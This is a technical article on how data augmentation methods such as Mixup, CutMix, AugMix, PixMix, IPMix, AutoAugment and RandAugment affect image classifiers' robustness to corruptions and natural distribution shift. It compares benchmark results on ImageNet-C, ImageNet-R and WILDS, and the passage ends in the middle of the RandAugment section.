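# Data augmentation for robustness to natural distribution shift

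## What is natural shift, and what does data augmentation do about it?

Data augmentation means altering a model's training examples, or adding new ones, so that the model trains on more varied data than its dataset contains. The usual alterations to photographs are mirroring, cropping, rotation, blurring and colour changes, and speech and text have their own equivalents. Augmentation is useful for small datasets because labelled data is expensive and altered copies are easy to make. Researchers also use it for the harder task of keeping a model accurate when the conditions it works in differ from those in its training data.

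Natural shift affects wildlife monitoring, where ecologists train classifiers to identify animals in pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) trained six neural networks on Parks Canada images from 36 locations. The best network correctly classified 95.6% of images from locations it had seen in training, but only 68.7% of images from new locations. All six networks were trained with image augmentation, so routine augmentation did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

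A fixed camera keeps photographing the same scene, and models learn to exploit the repeated background (Fergus, 2026, *Standing on Open Shoulders*). If most of the deer in a dataset appear beside one fallen log, a model can learn to predict "deer" from the log. The log is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't predict it in a new place. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) was the first controlled study of this failure, which much larger models have since reduced but not eliminated. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images and text about living things, at 546 camera traps without site-specific training. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them and was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

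### Shifts, domains and corruptions

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe it in terms of domains, sources of data with their own character, such as one camera, hospital or microphone. If domain $d$ produces data with distribution $P_d$, the training and test distributions are two mixtures of the same ingredients:

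$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

The weights $q_d$ give each domain's share. A camera installed after training has a training weight of zero, so the model must make predictions on a domain absent from its training data. In other applications, every domain appears in training but some are rare, and the model may be inaccurate on the rare ones.

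A natural shift comes from real differences in place, time, equipment, weather, style or population. A corruption is a programmed distortion of a test image, such as blur or noise, that leaves its label unchanged. Photographs taken in fog belong to a natural shift, while a clear photograph with computed fog added is a corruption. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) likewise call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images.

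Corruptions are convenient because an experimenter can apply them to any image, at any strength, and hold everything else constant. Natural shifts rarely allow that. Koh and colleagues list changes in illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of each animal from one camera trap to the next. Altering pixels can at best imitate the first five, and it doesn't change how often each animal appears. The causes can also be hard to separate. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a classifier's accuracy fell from 84.77% on African camera-trap images to 16.17% on American ones, but the two datasets also contain different species, so the drop reflects more than the change of place.

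### What augmentation changes in training

Ordinary training searches for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over $n$ labelled examples:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label, and $\mathcal L$ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. This average does not involve the test distribution. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) remark in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* that it is therefore unclear why a model that minimises the average should do well on different data.

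Augmented training replaces each example's loss with its expected loss over random transformations $t$ of that example:

$$\hat R_{\text{aug}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\Big[\mathcal L\big(y_i,f(t(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

$T$ is the augmentation policy, the rule for choosing which transformations to apply and how strongly. Over many passes through the data, the training program approximates the expectation by drawing a new transformation each time it uses an example. When a generative model supplies whole new images, the program instead takes some fraction of its examples from the generator and the rest from the original data.

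The transformation changes $x_i$ but not $y_i$, so the formula only makes sense if the transformation is label-preserving, meaning that the original label is still correct afterwards. Whether a transformation is label-preserving depends on the task. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored lower-case "b" is a "d", so a handwriting recognition model trained on mirrored letters would learn to label some d's as b's. Colour raises the same issue in Fergus's British woodlands, where conservation work depends on telling native red squirrels from invasive grey ones. Random colour changes are harmless to a model that separates squirrels from deer but risky for one that separates the two squirrels. The strength of the transformation also matters, since a light blur leaves a bird's markings visible but a heavy one can remove the marks that distinguish two species.

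A label-preserving augmentation may help in three ways:

- **It may simulate the coming condition.** Rain added to training photographs prepares a driving system for rain, to the extent that the artificial rain resembles the real thing. Wiles and colleagues make the general point that hand-designed augmentations work as well as they approximate the process that actually produces the images.
- **It may make the model ignore a feature.** If training randomises the background, the background no longer goes with the label, and the model gains nothing by using it. The randomised images need not look like anything real. In Wiles and colleagues' toy example, a model that names shapes after seeing them in red and blue should learn to disregard colour and then cope with green.
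- **It may merely reduce overfitting.** More variety makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples, and accuracy improves on familiar and unfamiliar data alike.

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes augmentation as adding information to training or enforcing invariance to corruptions. One augmentation can simulate a shifted condition, teach the model to ignore a feature, and reduce overfitting all at once. A single accuracy figure cannot separate these effects, but the pattern of gains gives some indication of which are present. Simulation should help most on the simulated condition and similar ones. Ignoring a feature should help wherever that feature varies, including in ways the augmentation didn't cover. Reduced overfitting alone should raise out-of-distribution accuracy about as much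 as the in-distribution gain would predict.

### The test sets

Several of the main test sets build on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made **ImageNet-C** by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. Three are kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and four are blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom). Snow, frost, fog and brightness make up a weather group, and the rest are digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. The quantity they set out to estimate is corruption accuracy, the expected accuracy over a set of corruptions $C$:

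$$\mathbb E_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

This measure is the share of test images from the ordinary distribution $D$ that the model gets right after a corruption $c$ is applied, averaged over randomly drawn corruptions. Research on adversarial examples instead studies how a model performs against the worst small distortion an attacker can find.

To score a model on each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network, so that inherently hard corruptions do not dominate the average. The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scores 76.7, so its errors are roughly three quarters of AlexNet's. Other researchers, including Siedel and colleagues, report plain average accuracy, where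 higher is better. Both methods weight every corruption equally, although some occur far more often in real camera images than others.

**ImageNet-R** varies the style of the images. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami, toys, tattoos and sculptures. Most came from Flickr, through searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", and paid annotators and then graduate students checked them. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so its training data contains few such pictures. The score is the error rate of a model's top guess, compared with its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. A plain ResNet-50 gets 63.9% of the renditions wrong, compared with 7.9% of the photographs.

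**PACS** and **OfficeHome** also vary style, on a smaller scale, and supply several domains for training. PACS has seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome has 65 classes of everyday objects, also in four domains: artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. To test generalisation to new domains, researchers usually train on three domains, measure accuracy on the fourth, and average the results over the four choices of test domain. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) objects that shifts between photographs and drawings leave out many of the changes that deployed systems meet.

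**WILDS**, a response to that complaint, collects ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications. The table gives the scores Koh and colleagues measured for training without any special method. The PovertyMap score is a correlation, the iWildCam score is macro F1, and the rest are percentages.

| Dataset and task | What varies | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
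| iWildCam: animal species in photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumour in tissue images | Hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: laboratory assay results for molecules | Molecular scaffold | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in field images | Country | Average accuracy over imaging sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
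| CivilComments: toxic online comments | Demographic group mentioned | Accuracy on the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: household wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon: star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
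| Py150: next token in program code | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The measured drop in performance depends on the score used. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species, then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. On iWildCam, macro F1 falls by 16 points at new cameras, while average accuracy falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Results also vary by chance. Across ten training runs on Camelyon17 that differed only in random seed, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a gain of two or three points from one run there is weak evidence of improvement.

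A model may also score lower on new data because that data is harder. Wheat heads, for example, are more difficult to pick out where farmers sow densely. Koh and colleagues checked for this where they could by adding some data from the test domains to the training set. On Camelyon17, adding a single slide from the test hospital raised accuracy on that hospital's other slides from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the shift was the main cause of the drop. They included only datasets with a large drop in WILDS and left out several real shifts that didn't appreciably hurt ordinary models, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often natural shift is a problem.

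### Separating robustness from accuracy

Models that are more accurate on standard test data tend to be more accurate on shifted data too, so a method may raise out-of-distribution accuracy only by producing a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness as a way to check for this. In their example, model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the standard set, compared with five for A.

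To turn this into a measure, Taori and colleagues plot many ordinary models, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. After a logit rescaling of both axes, which stretches them near 0% and 100%, the points lie close to a straight line. The line gives $\beta(x)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

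$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the line predicts 70% accuracy under shift for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 80% for a model with 90%. Then A's effective robustness is +5 points and B's is −4.

A positive $\rho$ can mislead on its own. A method that lowers standard accuracy also lowers the expected shifted accuracy, so it can earn a positive $\rho$ while doing worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from adding the method to a given model, and want both numbers to be positive. The line that predicts shifted accuracy depends on the shift and on which models count as ordinary. The correlation between standard and shifted accuracy has held up in later work. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark with gradually increasing shifts, found that larger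 models lost less accuracy and that their higher standard accuracy explained the advantage.

### When the test is supposed to be a surprise

All of these test sets stand in for conditions that nobody foresaw, but they do this poorly when augmentation trains a model on similar images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, because a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They do allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random number from a flat range. Gaussian noise, which is in the test, draws that number from a bell curve instead, and the results look much alike. A model trained on uniform noise, as the rule allows, may therefore do well on Gaussian noise when it has learned only to handle grainy pictures. The four extra corruptions they supply for tuning have the same weakness, since one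 is Gaussian blur and the test contains four other blurs. For this reason, a later test set, ImageNet-C-bar, uses ten corruptions chosen to be unlike the originals.

Augmentations can also be matched to the shift in a natural test set. Some augmentations restyle training photographs as artworks, and ImageNet-R contains paintings. In Camelyon17, the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue, so randomising colour in training uses knowledge of the test. Koh and colleagues therefore keep two leaderboards, one that bars colour-specific techniques and one that allows them. A hospital that wants a working tumour detector has no reason to observe that bar and should use what it knows about stains, which is the idea behind targeted augmentation. But the resulting score mainly measures how well the model handles differences in staining, and is weak evidence of how it would handle a change that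 nobody had anticipated.

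## Does mixing images make a classifier more robust?

Mixup and CutMix combine two labelled training images, while AugMix, PixMix and IPMix work on one labelled image at a time. AugMix blends several altered versions of the image, and PixMix and IPMix blend in unlabelled patterns such as fractals. On small corrupted images, the single-image methods have cut error by about a third or more, whereas Mixup has brought modest gains and CutMix almost none. On real pictures in a different style, all the gains are smaller, and CutMix makes the results worse.

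### Mixup and CutMix

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages of random pairs of examples. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be two images and $y_i$ and $y_j$ their labels, written as lists with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The new example is

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, mixup blends the pixels of a dog photograph and a cat photograph in a 70 to 30 ratio and trains the model to predict 70% dog and 30% cat. Mixup is not label-preserving, because it changes the label along with the image.

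The training program draws $\lambda$ from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ every value is equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ puts most draws close to 0 or 1, so that one image dominates, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the method becomes ordinary training. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values made the networks underfit.

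Ordinary training checks a network's predictions only at the training examples, and a large network can fit those while its predictions change sharply between them. Mixup sets a target at every point on the line between two examples, so predictions should move steadily from one label to the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that this linear behaviour is about the simplest a model can have and that it reduces erratic predictions outside the training data. They compared networks trained with and without Mixup on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at points between pairs of training images. The Mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input.

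A steadier network might also classify a photograph the same way when it becomes slightly blurred or noisy. Mixup doesn't guarantee this, because it only controls predictions along the lines between training images, and blur and noise don't generally move an image along those lines.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example of the smoothing that can be worked by hand. The input is either −1 or 1, and the positive label occurs a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters at 1. A logistic model $p(x)=\sigma(b+wx)$ under ordinary training matches those frequencies exactly, with $b=0$ and $w=\ln 3$. Mixup adds training points between the two inputs. At $x=0.5$ the mixed labels average 0.625, but the ordinary solution predicts 0.634, and it is also overconfident everywhere else between the midpoint and either end. Mixup therefore produces a flatter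 slope, and so a different model, from the same data.

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions on the data, a sufficiently powerful classifier trained with Mixup also minimises the ordinary training error. The paper also constructs a dataset for which this fails. A related practical risk is manifold intrusion, where an augmented image looks like a real example of another class and so carries the wrong label.

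Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that Mixup's double exposures look unnatural and confuse a model about where the object is. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image into another:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B \qquad\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image, and the pasted class gets the same fraction of the label. With $\lambda=0.75$ and a $224\times224$ image, the rectangle is $112\times112$ pixels and the pasted class gets a quarter of the label.

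CutMix works well on ordinary test images. It reduced a ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 23.68% to 21.40%, compared with 22.58% for Mixup. Yun and colleagues also report better robustness, but they tested it on images with blacked-out regions, blends of two classes and adversarial examples, not on images with blur, noise or weather effects.

### Why pasted patches do little for corrupted images

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes that comparison on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply ImageNet-C's corruptions to small images from 10 and 100 classes. The table gives error rates averaged over four networks. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image.

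| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (flips and crops) | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Cutout | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| CutMix | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 38.3 |

CutMix probably did poorly because it leaves fine detail intact. Blur and noise damage texture across the whole image, but a CutMix image is as sharp as its source photographs, both inside and outside the patch. A model trained on such images can keep relying on fine texture, and having to name a class from a small, clean fragment may even encourage this. Mixup lowers the contrast of both images and overlays each with detail from the other, which could explain why it helps somewhat. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues found a similar weakness with Cutout. When they added fine repeating patterns to test images, an ordinary network's error rates exceeded 80%, and a network trained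 with Cutout was about as fragile.

*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) gathers results from many networks and reports that none of Cutout, Mixup and CutMix did substantially better than the baseline on CIFAR-100-C.

CutMix can also make a model more fragile. *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-50 models on ImageNet images altered by random replacement, in which foreign content replaces part of the photograph. Error was 41.7% with ordinary training, 39.4% with Mixup and 46.2% with CutMix. The higher error fits with how CutMix trains a model to treat a foreign patch as evidence of a second class. In the same comparison, CutMix did reduce error under Gaussian noise, from 29.1% to 27.1%.

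### AugMix

AugMix starts from a problem with simple augmentation. A network trained on one fixed distortion tends to memorise it and gains little on others, so training needs variety. But applying many operations in a row soon makes an image unrecognisable. AugMix gets variety from several short chains of operations and averages their results:

1. Choose three chains, each with one to three operations picked at random from a list that includes rotation, translation, posterising (using fewer colour levels) and solarising (inverting bright pixels). The strength of each operation is random too.
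2. Apply each chain separately to the original image $x$, which gives three altered versions $c_1(x)$, $c_2(x)$ and $c_3(x)$.
3. Draw three weights that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares, and average the versions with those weights.
4. Draw a further weight $m$ from a Beta distribution and blend the average with the original.

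The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

If $m=0.4$ and the Dirichlet weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original has a weight of 40% in the final image, and the three altered versions have weights of 30%, 18% and 12%. All four come from the same photograph, so the label usually still applies.

The program runs these steps twice to get two different mixed images, then adds a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different predictions on different versions of one example. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's predicted class probabilities for the original and the two mixed images. The full training loss is

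$$\mathcal L(p_0,y)+\gamma\,\text{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance of the three predictions from their mean $\bar p$:

$$\text{JS}=\tfrac13\Big(\text{KL}[p_0\|\bar p]+\text{KL}[p_1\|\bar p]+\text{KL}[p_2\|\bar p]\Big) \qquad \text{KL}[p\|q]=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose there are two classes and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original, (0.7, 0.3) for one mixed image and (0.5, 0.5) for the other. The mean is (0.7, 0.3). The first prediction contributes $0.9\ln(0.9/0.7)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.3)\approx0.116$, the second contributes 0 because it equals the mean, and the third contributes about 0.087. The penalty is a third of the total, or about 0.068 nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural. It is zero if all three predictions agree, and with two classes it can't exceed $\ln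 2\approx0.69$. The mixed images affect training through this penalty, which pulls the three predictions together even if all three are wrong. The model has to learn the correct class from the ordinary loss on the original image, which is the only part of the loss that uses the label.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different parts of the method removed, which separates the contribution of the mixing from that of the loss:

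| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains, no consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed chains and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The random operations alone account for more than half of the improvement on both test sets. Mixing the chains then reduces error by almost four points, and the consistency loss reduces it by another two to four. The consistency loss adds the most computation because the network has to process three images for every training example.

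On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on ordinary images from 23.9% to 22.4%. These were leading results in 2019, but the baseline was weak, since the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had tested had a mean corruption error of 76.7.

To keep the test corruptions out of training, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues used no noise or blur and dropped the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations from their list of augmentations. But the blended images can still resemble some of the corruptions. Averaging shifted and rotated copies of an image doubles edges and reduces contrast, and AugMix's two largest gains on ImageNet-C were in contrast, where error relative to AlexNet fell from 79 to 58, and motion blur, where it fell from 84 to 66. ImageNet-C-bar is a better test of whether the gains extend to unexpected corruptions.

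### PixMix and IPMix

AugMix only rearranges what is already in a photograph. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) proposed adding structure from other images. They collected 14,230 fractals from the art website DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. Unlike random noise, these pictures contain organised shapes and contours, but they belong to no class, so a photograph mixed with them keeps its label.

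PixMix starts with either the original photograph or an altered copy, with equal probability. It then performs a random number of mixing rounds, up to four. Each round combines the current image $u$ with a second image $v$, which is either a pattern from the collection or a newly altered copy of the photograph. PixMix either adds the two images, as $au+bv$, or multiplies them, as $u^a v^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are random and need not sum to one. Adding overlays one image on the other, while multiplying lets the dark parts of one darken the other.

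On CIFAR-100-C, PixMix had 30.5% error, compared with 50.0% for standard training and 35.4% for AugMix. However, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues ran AugMix without its consistency loss, which needs at least three times the memory per batch. In a later test in *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023), the same type of network had 33.3% error with AugMix and 31.1% with PixMix, so the true difference may be closer to two points than five. PixMix still takes less compute, because it uses about two augmentation operations per image on average, while AugMix can use nine, and it needs no extra passes through the network.

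Mixing in some outside picture matters more than which patterns are used. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues replaced the fractals and feature visualisations with 300,000 random real images, CIFAR-100-C error rose only from 30.5% to 34.5%, still far below the error with standard training. When they mixed only copies of the photograph, performance fell severely.

IPMix combines parts of all these methods. Like AugMix, it builds several chains and blends them with Dirichlet and Beta weights, but each step in a chain may be an ordinary image operation, a fractal blended over the whole image, or a fractal blended into one patch. Some patches are long and thin. The label never changes. Huang and colleagues measured an average error of 28.3% on CIFAR-100-C across four networks, compared with 30.3% for PixMix, 33.4% for AugMix and 50.0% for standard training. Removing any one of the three kinds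 of step made the results worse.

Huang and colleagues say that IPMix adds only limited computation, because it needs neither a search for the best policy nor an analysis of each image's content. They also say its operations do not overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, but brightness is both one of the operations they name and one of the 15 corruptions. This overlap could account for part of IPMix's advantage, though probably a small part.

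Combining mixing methods doesn't always make a classifier more robust. Huang and colleagues combined the older methods on CIFAR-100. Mixup alone reduced corruption error from 50.0% to 45.9%. Adding CutMix left it at 46.1%, and adding AugMix as well raised it to 50.1%, even though AugMix reduces error when used alone. They suggest that the combined distortions made the images too hard to learn from. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues found a similar but milder effect, in which CIFAR-10-C error rose from 11.2% to 13.3% when they applied AugMix on top of Mixup.

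### Mixing the important parts

CutMix chooses its rectangle at random, so a patch from a cat photograph may show only carpet while the label is still 25% cat. Saliency-based methods try to avoid this by estimating which regions matter most for classification and keeping those regions in the mixed image. Puzzle Mix rearranges pieces of two images so that the salient parts of both stay visible. AutoMix trains a second network to produce the mixed images, and AdAutoMix trains that network to make them difficult for the classifier.

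In *S²-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with their own, which takes salient patches from an image, blends in fractals, rotates or blurs the patches, and mixes them back into the same image. The results are for a ResNet-18, converted here from accuracy to error:

| Training method | CIFAR-100 error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 20.55 | 53.34 |
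| FMix (irregular masks) | 21.09 | 49.42 |
| Puzzle Mix | 20.04 | 48.96 |
| AutoMix | 19.98 | 49.25 |
| AdAutoMix | 18.45 | 48.56 |
| S²-FracMix | 17.26 | 46.16 |

CutMix comes last on corrupted images, about four points behind the saliency-based and learned methods. But the table omits the strongest competitors, AugMix, PixMix and IPMix. Huang and colleagues, who also tested a ResNet-18, measured 50.0% error for standard training, 35.0% for AugMix, 31.4% for PixMix and 29.9% for IPMix. The 2026 comparison used 19 corruption types and the earlier one used 15, but that difference is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between S²-FracMix and AugMix.

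The advantage of S²-FracMix over AdAutoMix is also uncertain. In their main comparison, Islam and colleagues took the older methods' scores from *Adversarial AutoMixup* (2023), which introduced AdAutoMix, and they may have done the same for the corruption test instead of training the models again. The table's gap between AdAutoMix and AutoMix on clean images, 1.53 points, matches the gain reported in 2023, but its gap on corrupted images is 0.69 points, compared with the reported 0.40. AdAutoMix's CIFAR-100 error is lower in the main comparison, at 17.68%, so the corruption test seems to have used a weaker AdAutoMix model. S²-FracMix also blurs parts of its training images, and the test includes blurred images.

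Published error rates for saliency-based mixing differ widely. Huang and colleagues report 37.9% error on CIFAR-100-C for Puzzle Mix with a Wide ResNet, compared with 48.96% in the 2026 table. The choice of network doesn't explain the difference, because standard training gave almost the same error on both networks in their tests. The benefit of saliency-based mixing by itself will remain unclear until someone tests all the methods under one protocol.

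There is better evidence for combining image mixing with AugMix. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) reports that mixing pairs of AugMix images by saliency, without the consistency loss, lowered error by 2.31 points on CIFAR-100-C and 3.95 points on clean images compared with AugMix. This method needed one additional network evaluation per batch, while the consistency loss needs two. The gain on clean images is useful because AugMix does little to improve accuracy on them, as *AutoMix* (2021) also points out.

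### Results on natural images

All the CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C results concern corruptions. Evidence on natural shift comes mainly from the renditions in ImageNet-R. Huang and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, which consists of real photographs selected because an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified them. Their ResNet-50 results were:

| Training method | ImageNet error (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
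|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 78.6 | 64.0 | 2.2 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 5.2 |
| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 | 7.2 |
| AugMix | 22.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 3.8 |
| PixMix | 22.4 | 65.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| IPMix | 22.2 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 6.6 |

AugMix's advantage over Mixup is much smaller on renditions than on corruptions. Its mean corruption error is eight points lower than Mixup's, but its ImageNet-R error is only 0.6 points lower. Both methods also improve accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by about the same amount, so much of their small gain on ImageNet-R may come from better classification in general. CutMix also improves ordinary accuracy, but it raises error on renditions by 2.5 points, so its relative robustness on this shift is negative.

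PixMix reduces error on ImageNet-R by 4.2 points and IPMix by 6.6, while both improve results on ordinary images by less than two points. The gains on ImageNet-R may be larger because fractals laid over a photograph obscure its texture, which pushes the model to rely on the outlines and shapes that a drawing or sculpture shares with the real object. A model trained with IPMix still misclassifies more than half of the renditions in ImageNet-R.

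The ranking is different on ImageNet-A, where CutMix comes first and AugMix last of the five mixing methods. This comparison is harder to interpret because the photographs were chosen so that a standard ResNet-50 would score near zero, and almost any change in training will recover some of them. CutMix's 7.2% accuracy is also too low to be useful in practice. Neither test set involves a new camera, hospital or country, the kinds of change that WILDS measures.

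## Do searched or random augmentation policies help under shift?

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, which finds an augmentation policy by trial and error. The search optimizes accuracy on ordinary images, but the policy it finds also reduces errors on many corruptions. Later methods replaced most or all of the search with random choices and did as well or better on ordinary images. There is less evidence on natural shift, and it comes mainly from a re-collected set of small photographs and a 2026 benchmark of vein recognition.

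### AutoAugment

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, wanted to automate a choice that researchers had made by hand for each dataset. They began with 16 operations, including rotation, shearing, solarising and changes of colour. Each operation in a policy has a probability, chosen from 11 values, and a magnitude, chosen from ten. Two operations in sequence form a sub-policy, and five sub-policies form a policy. The number of possible policies is therefore

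$$(16\times11\times10)^{10}\approx2.9\times10^{32}$$

For each training image, the program picks one sub-policy at random. For photographs of house numbers, one sub-policy the search found shears the image with probability 0.9 and then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. It applies both operations 72% of the time and neither 2% of the time.

The search repeats four steps:

1. A controller, which is a small recurrent network, proposes a policy by making 30 choices: an operation, a probability and a magnitude for each of the ten slots.
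2. A second network trains from scratch with that policy. For CIFAR-10 this is a small Wide-ResNet, trained on 4,000 images for 120 epochs.
3. The program measures the second network's accuracy on held-out validation images and uses it as the reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that choices with high rewards become more likely.

The controller tries about 15,000 policies per dataset, and the five best are merged into a final policy of 25 sub-policies. The search took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

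This reward does not measure robustness, because the validation images come from the same distribution as the training images. A policy that lowers accuracy on clear photographs by a tenth of a point gets a lower reward, even if it would raise accuracy in fog by ten points. The search also adapts to the dataset it runs on. It often chose colour inversion for house numbers, where only the contrast between digit and background matters, but almost never for CIFAR-10. When Cubuk and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 policy on house numbers, it helped only slightly, and less than the policy found on house numbers.

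### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the search to two numbers: $N$, how many operations to apply to each image, and $M$, the strength they all share. It draws each operation with equal probability from a list of 14.

Suppose $N=2$ and $M=6$ on a scale from 0 to 10, and the program draws "rotate" and then "colour" for a photograph of a fox. Rotation goes up to 30 degrees, so the photograph turns by 18 degrees. The colour setting runs from 0.1 (nearly grey) to 1.9, and 1 leaves the image unchanged, so a strength of 6 gives $0.1+0.6\times1.8=1.18$, which makes the colours slightly richer. The label is still "fox". The program draws again from the $14^2=196$ ordered pairs of operations each time it uses the photograph. $M$ is a rough measure of distortion, since a strength of 5 would rotate the photograph by 15 degrees but leave its colours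 unchanged.

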